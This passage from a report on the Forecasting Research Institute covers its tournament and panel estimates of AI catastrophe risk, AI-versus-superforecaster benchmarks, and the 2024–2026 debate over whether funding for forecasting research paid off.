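The scores did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, although FRI had hoped they would. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

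This weakens the argument that the lower estimates deserve more trust because they came from the people best at predicting others' forecasts. The people who predicted events well did not tend to give lower estimates.

The result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions, or that high and low estimates are equally reasonable. There were only 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI, and nearly everyone in the tournament was either a specialist or a proven forecaster, so there was little variation in skill to correlate with anything. As Karger had predicted, the short-run forecasts of worried and unworried participants were also too similar for the results to favour either side strongly.

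The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others cover the arrival of advanced AI, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, global temperature, and the use of nuclear weapons. Both groups also expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. FRI can then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction, which would be a better test than the one it had in 2025.

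### A standing panel of experts

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, industry and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. Although the names differ, LEAP is probably the "AI Progress Forecasting Panel" that Open Philanthropy funded in October 2024, because the timing fits and the stated subjects are nearly identical. That grant covered two years, and FRI has described LEAP as a three-year survey, so the grant is unlikely to have paid for the whole survey.

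In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, again meaning the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table lists these medians alongside the XPT's figures and those of an AI-run forecasting project that FRI launched in September 2026.

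| Median estimate of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

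The LEAP experts' figure for 2100 is less than half the XPT AI experts' figure, even though AI advanced faster than expected in the four years between the surveys. This gives some support to critics who thought the XPT had attracted unusually worried experts. But the questions were worded slightly differently, and how dangerous AI seems depends a great deal on how quickly one expects it to improve. In the rapid scenario, the LEAP experts' figure is 10%, close to the XPT experts' 12%.

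Superforecasters now expect advanced AI about as soon as experts do. In the XPT, they expected it 14 years later than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 superforecasters expected AGI in 2047 and experts in 2050. These dates are for when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, assuming this happens before 2100. Panellists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points in nine months, about twice as much as the experts'. These aren't the same people as in the XPT, and the definitions of advanced AI differ, but progress in AI seems to have done more to close the gap in timelines than months of argument did.

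Early results suggest that the panel, too, has expected slower progress than has occurred. In the same survey, panellists forecast METR's "time horizon" at the end of 2026. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the best AI completes 80% of the time. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

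In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared more of its forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. His forecast was higher than most panellists', but AI had reached 94% by September.

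The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The panel's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward, by 2040. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. Todd is one panellist and reviewed only a handful of questions, so a full scoring could look different.

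### Forecasts by AI systems

If AI systems can forecast as well as superforecasters, studies that once took months and large payments become quick and cheap. FRI's ForecastBench measures how close they are to that level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that models are tested on events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from databases of share prices, conflict deaths and the like.

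In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over large language models. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This means the data could not rule out equal accuracy, but did not establish it either. The superforecasters had last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

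Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, objected strongly in *Not So Fast* (2026). It complained that the human baseline came from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. It also questioned whether the models were forecasting at all. They can see the market price on many questions, and one earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten the market price after allowing for the number of tests. The market questions may therefore be a poor way to tell skilled forecasters from those that are good at copying the price.

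However, a contest with up-to-date human forecasts produced a result consistent with FRI's finding. The forecasting site Metaculus pits a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. In the summer of 2026 the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier they had won by 20. Humans still took the top four individual places.

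In September 2026 FRI applied AI forecasting to the XPT's subject with the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), four leading models search the web each week and estimate the chances of various disasters. FRI publishes the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first figures for 2100 as 12.3% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 19% for one from any cause, compared with 12% and 20% from the XPT's experts.

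The match is striking, but it doesn't show that the experts are right. The models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may be finding and repeating published estimates, including FRI's. Their estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their good record comes from questions that resolve soon. Among the XPT's human participants, accuracy on such questions did not predict their views about 2100, and there is no evidence yet that it is more informative for models.

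AIRO can repeat the same questions every week and show how the answers change with events. It also includes "what if" questions. When the models were asked to assume that AI would improve faster than they expected over the next six months, their estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that FRI had tested models on conditional questions like this about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander added that AI forecasters, like human ones, tend to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

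## How the results were used and whether the money was well spent

When FRI published the XPT's results in July 2023, readers argued mostly about AI. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about an eighth of the experts'. Some readers concluded that AI specialists exaggerate the danger, while others concluded that superforecasters know too little about AI to judge it.

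### How readers took the gap

Much of the argument took place under a blog post by Alexander, also released as an audio episode, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). Alexander was more worried about AI than the superforecasters were, and wrote that the study "could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat". He asked whether someone may still disagree with the combined opinion of experts and proven forecasters. He found it harder to defer to the superforecasters after reading their arguments, because he had already rejected the same arguments from other people.

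As a compromise, he considered acting on the consensus but still telling people his own estimate, because opinions can get counted twice when people announce adjusted figures. If someone at 20% moves halfway towards a sceptic at 2% and announces 11%, a third person who averages the two announced figures gets 6.5%, which gives the sceptic's view three times the weight of the other.

Commenters who thought the fears were exaggerated argued that experts often enter the field of existential risk because they already expect a disaster, and then have jobs to protect. Another commenter thought a ten-year-old could follow the case for extinction by AI, so the superforecasters had probably heard it and found it implausible.

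Readers on the other side doubted the superforecasters. One participant, whom FRI had apparently counted as a superforecaster, denied being one and recalled a teammate who held that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another reader guessed that the best physicists of 1935 would have given almost no chance to an atomic bomb within ten years. Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, and one could also list many feared disasters that never happened. Another participant made a similar complaint about the people worried about AI, saying that most of them seemed to have only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

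More usefully, a reader on another forum pointed out that several forecasters with very strong records, including a team called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. So people with good forecasting records don't reliably arrive at the low figure.

It is unclear how much of the press coverage was about the XPT. Rosenberg lists the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and Bloomberg among the outlets that have cited FRI's research, but those citations cover subjects ranging from biological weapons to the economy. In 2025, a Vox columnist cited the tournament as a promising way to judge between well-informed people who disagree about the pace of AI progress.

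The careers advice group 80,000 Hours used FRI's follow-up study in a newsletter, *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. The newsletter centred on the study's finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, which 80,000 Hours saw as a reason for concern.

### Effects on beliefs and grants

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have said publicly whether the results changed its own view of the risk from AI. The nearest thing is a 2024 comment by Tereick, defending the new forecasting programme against sceptical commenters, which said that the XPT had "certainly affected the personal beliefs of some people in the EA [effective altruism] community" and had influenced funding and careers through them. Tereick didn't name anyone or say whether these people had become more worried or less. Another commenter in the thread thought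 it very unlikely that the superforecasters' low estimates had changed how effective altruists spend their money.

Rosenberg gave a more specific example in a comment on Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). He said the XPT had partly inspired Open Philanthropy to request proposals for better AI benchmarks, standard tests of what models can do. The tournament's forecasters expected models to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but those scores were not going to settle the argument about risk.

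The text of the request supports Rosenberg. The request, about which Open Philanthropy held a webinar in November 2023, cites the XPT in two notes. The first gives the tournament as an example of debate failing to produce agreement. In the second, Open Philanthropy noted that sceptical and worried experts had made the same forecasts on familiar benchmarks, whereas the follow-up study suggested that harder and more realistic tests might change people's minds. Open Philanthropy wanted tests of AI "agents", systems that carry out open-ended tasks using tools such as a web browser. The tasks had to resemble real work, and the hardest had to be important enough that success would make a sceptic reconsider. Low scores should also reassure someone who feared a catastrophe soon.

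So Open Philanthropy used the XPT as evidence that the disagreement was hard to resolve, not that the risk was low. It had other reasons for the request, including many researchers' complaints about existing benchmarks, and might well have made it without the tournament.

The request led to $25 million in grants. One was the $100,000 for FRI's forecasting benchmark, judging by how Open Philanthropy describes the call that funded it. That was 0.4% of the total and well below $300,000, the bottom of Open Philanthropy's expected range. Karger had commented on a draft of the request, so FRI had a small part in shaping a programme that later funded it. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, credits an Open Philanthropy grant covering three years of upkeep. This may be the same grant, but the acknowledgement doesn't give the amount.

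Open Philanthropy also requested research on how large language models (LLMs) affect the world. That companion request, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, listed the XPT as an example of the kind of project Open Philanthropy might support. By May 2024, Open Philanthropy had made $2 million in grants through this request, including one for a forthcoming panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. That was probably FRI's panel, which Open Philanthropy describes in similar terms, although the grant record is dated October 2024 and does not mention the request. If it was, FRI received more than half of the $2 million, and the clearest public signs of the XPT in Open Philanthropy's grantmaking include more money for FRI.

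### The argument in 2024

Tereick was answering sceptical comments, including a long one from Lifland, who thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants. Lifland agreed with a view he had often heard, that effective altruists overrate forecasting as a cause while the rest of the world underrates it.

Part of his case was that superforecasters are "not magic". They come from the small group of people who make a hundred or so forecasts on a public site, and he guessed that 30–60% of people working full-time on AI safety could earn the title if they put in the time. If he is right, the XPT's two groups differed less in forecasting ability than one would assume from their labels. The superforecasters' famous victory over intelligence analysts is also weaker evidence of their skill than it looks, because their side pooled its forecasts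 with a purpose-built algorithm while the analysts used a thinly traded prediction market. The comparison therefore partly tested the pooling methods.

Lifland also questioned how far forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. Choosing a chess move means forecasting which move will win, but anyone wanting a good move would ask a grandmaster rather than a superforecaster. In geopolitics, generalists do well. Lifland did not know where long-term AI forecasts fall between these two cases. He thought how well generalists do depended more on how specialised and complex a question is than on how soon it resolves.

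Lifland was affiliated with two groups that have run forecasting projects, Samotsvety and Sage, so he was partly arguing against his own side. But he made an exception for forecasting closely tied to AI, his own field of research. His ranking also depended on his view that superhuman AI might arrive soon (he gave it about a 15% chance by 2027), which made slower, more general projects look less valuable. He said he wasn't confident that the programme shouldn't exist, and later said he had probably overstated a few points.

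Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, replied that the comparison with AI safety was unfair because that field had had more time and money to mature. He compared forecasting to accounting, which rarely leads to one dramatic decision but keeps an organisation on course. But if forecasting works this way, it would be hard to tell a useful programme from a useless one.

In a single reply to the sceptics, Tereick conceded that forecasting based on human judgment had been less successful than people might have expected ten years earlier, but pointed out that forecasting with statistical models is already a large industry in finance, marketing and sport. Tereick thought judgment-based forecasting might be a harder version of the same problem, and one that no single company has enough reason to pay to solve. Tereick also argued that more accurate information should lead to better decisions,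 and that Open Philanthropy was spending only a small share of its money on forecasting. As head of the programme, Tereick had an obvious interest in defending it, but also set a test, which was whether forecasting would look like a success in five to ten years. Tereick thought that success would probably depend on thinking hard about forecasting's value to decision-makers.

Several commenters thought this was exactly what the field lacked. One imagined telling an official that Vladimir Putin had a 26% chance of losing power within two years, and the official replying, "so what?" The forecast doesn't cover what would happen to Ukraine afterwards. Coefficient Giving later made much the same point when it told grant applicants that a candidate's chance of winning an election might move from 45% to 60% without giving most people a reason to act differently. It preferred conditional forecasts,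 such as a forecast of emissions if a government introduces a particular carbon tax.

### The argument in 2026

Abramovitch wanted effective altruists to stop funding forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, where people bet real money. He pointed out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

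His main argument was that effective altruists had, by his count, spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, yet he could find no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something that mattered. For other causes, he could point to hens out of cages, lives saved from malaria and AI laws that had passed or nearly passed. He argued that funders who defend speculative grants on the grounds that one great success can make up for many failures must also stop funding when no success comes. He suspected that forecasting survived because effective altruists enjoyed it as a game.

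The $100 million figure is rough. Abramovitch added it up from the funder's spreadsheets, and the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, told him it had not received the millions he attributed to it. FRI's $18.3 million would be less than a fifth of the total, so a judgment about the whole field could be wrong for FRI. Much of his criticism was also about prediction markets and forecasting websites, and FRI runs neither.

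Some defenders of forecasting agreed with part of his case. The Swift Centre's representative thought the field had probably received too much money, most of it for platforms and research, and that funders should have paid for direct work with decision-makers, which the Swift Centre sells. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which has made many forecasting grants, saw little value in making forecasts even more precise, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. But this commenter thought it was far too early to call the work a failure, and that making forecasts could itself help an institution by forcing its staff to ask clear questions and bring important disagreements into the open.

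Another commenter suggested, as a possible counterexample, that research partly by Open Philanthropy on how hard it would be to produce cultured meat cheaply had plausibly redirected millions of dollars towards better projects, such as campaigns against cages. Someone else doubted that the research had moved people in the right direction.

Abramovitch also claimed that asking three smart people would often be more useful than running a prediction market. A researcher who works on a site for forecasting the results of social science experiments replied that even five forecasts capture much of the benefit of a crowd, and that people know this only because somebody studied forecasting.

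### Rosenberg's defence of FRI

Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive and co-founder, replied at length under Abramovitch's post. He shared many of the concerns but thought FRI had already influenced important decisions, mostly in ways it could not make public. He said FRI had advised senior US national security officials, done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, and informed AI companies' scaling policies, which are rules about the safeguards a company needs as its models become more capable. As public evidence, he pointed to the benchmark request and to citations in the International AI Safety Report and other major reports for policymakers.

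Citations show that people read the research, but not that it improved their decisions. The private cases might show such improvement. Rosenberg said FRI had shared them mainly with its funders, who assessed their value. The funder may have better evidence than its critics, but outsiders can't check it. Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and said he might change his mind if he saw the details.

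Rosenberg thought FRI should be compared with think tanks and with research groups such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI, whose benefits are widely spread and hard to measure. But he had been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate such organisations. The comparison therefore helps explain why FRI's evidence is thin, though it doesn't show that the money was well spent. Abramovitch replied that Rosenberg's argument gave no reason to fund FRI over any other group with diffuse benefits. He wanted FRI to estimate how much money was at stake in each decision and how much FRI had changed the outcome.

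The benchmark request is the easiest case to estimate because the amount, $25 million, is public. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the XPT made the request 10% more likely to happen, and that the benchmarks were worth 20% more than whatever else the money would have bought. The tournament's contribution would then be worth $500,000 (0.1 × 0.2 × $25 million), close to the $572,000 budget that the Long-Term Future Fund recorded for it. More generous guesses of 30% and 100% would give $7.5 million, still well short of what FRI has received in total. A modest influence on one large programme could therefore justify the tournament's budget, but it would not come close to justifying all of FRI's funding. This calculation leaves out everything else FRI has done.

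Rosenberg said the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it". Both experts and superforecasters had underwhelmed him because they so often underestimated AI progress. He thought documenting that error was useful, but that identifying people worth trusting would be much more useful, and FRI was trying to do this with its expert panel. He had also expected to find more experts who predicted that AI would soon transform the world. Without more of them, FRI couldn't properly test that view against the view that change would be more gradual.

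He was more hopeful about the future, mainly because AI might soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. Abramovitch answered that people in almost every field can say that AI will transform it, and asked when, if ever, it would be reasonable to give up.

Another critic pointed out that Rosenberg's case rested mostly on AI, and argued that FRI should have to compete with other AI safety projects for money. Rosenberg broadly agreed. Most of FRI's funding had gone to work on AI, and he thought measuring and forecasting AI belonged alongside technical safety research and governance.

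Another objection came from a commenter who considered the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk absurdly low and argued that FRI's advice had plausibly made AI companies' scaling policies worse. Rosenberg replied that this work had mostly concerned AI's role in biological and cyber attacks, and which safeguards would help. He said superforecasters' and specialists' views on those subjects had so far been relatively close.

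If that is right, FRI wasn't giving companies the superforecasters' side of the XPT's dispute about extinction. Both groups could still underestimate the risk of biological and cyber attacks. The commenter had no evidence that any policy had become weaker, and FRI's advice is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any did.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

The Forecasting Fund had already closed when Abramovitch published his post, which he had kept in draft for three years. Coefficient Giving announced on 25 February 2026 that it was winding the fund down. It had just finished taking applications for projects using AI to improve forecasting and reasoning, and had planned to award about $8–10 million. It promised to keep evaluating the proposals but expected to fund fewer than it had announced.

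The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure or mentions FRI, the XPT or the accuracy of anyone's forecasts. The forecaster Nuño Sempere discussed the closure in a newsletter, but only for paying subscribers.

The fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to a commenter on Abramovitch's post, so it was not winding down for lack of recent activity. If that total includes FRI's February 2025 award, the award made up nearly two-thirds of it. The award covers three years, which would take it to early 2028, and neither notice mentions any change to it.

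The same commenter thought the new arrangement might improve forecasting grants, because the grants would presumably have to meet the same standard as a fund's other projects. Abramovitch was glad to see the fund close but doubted the spending would stop. He expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.
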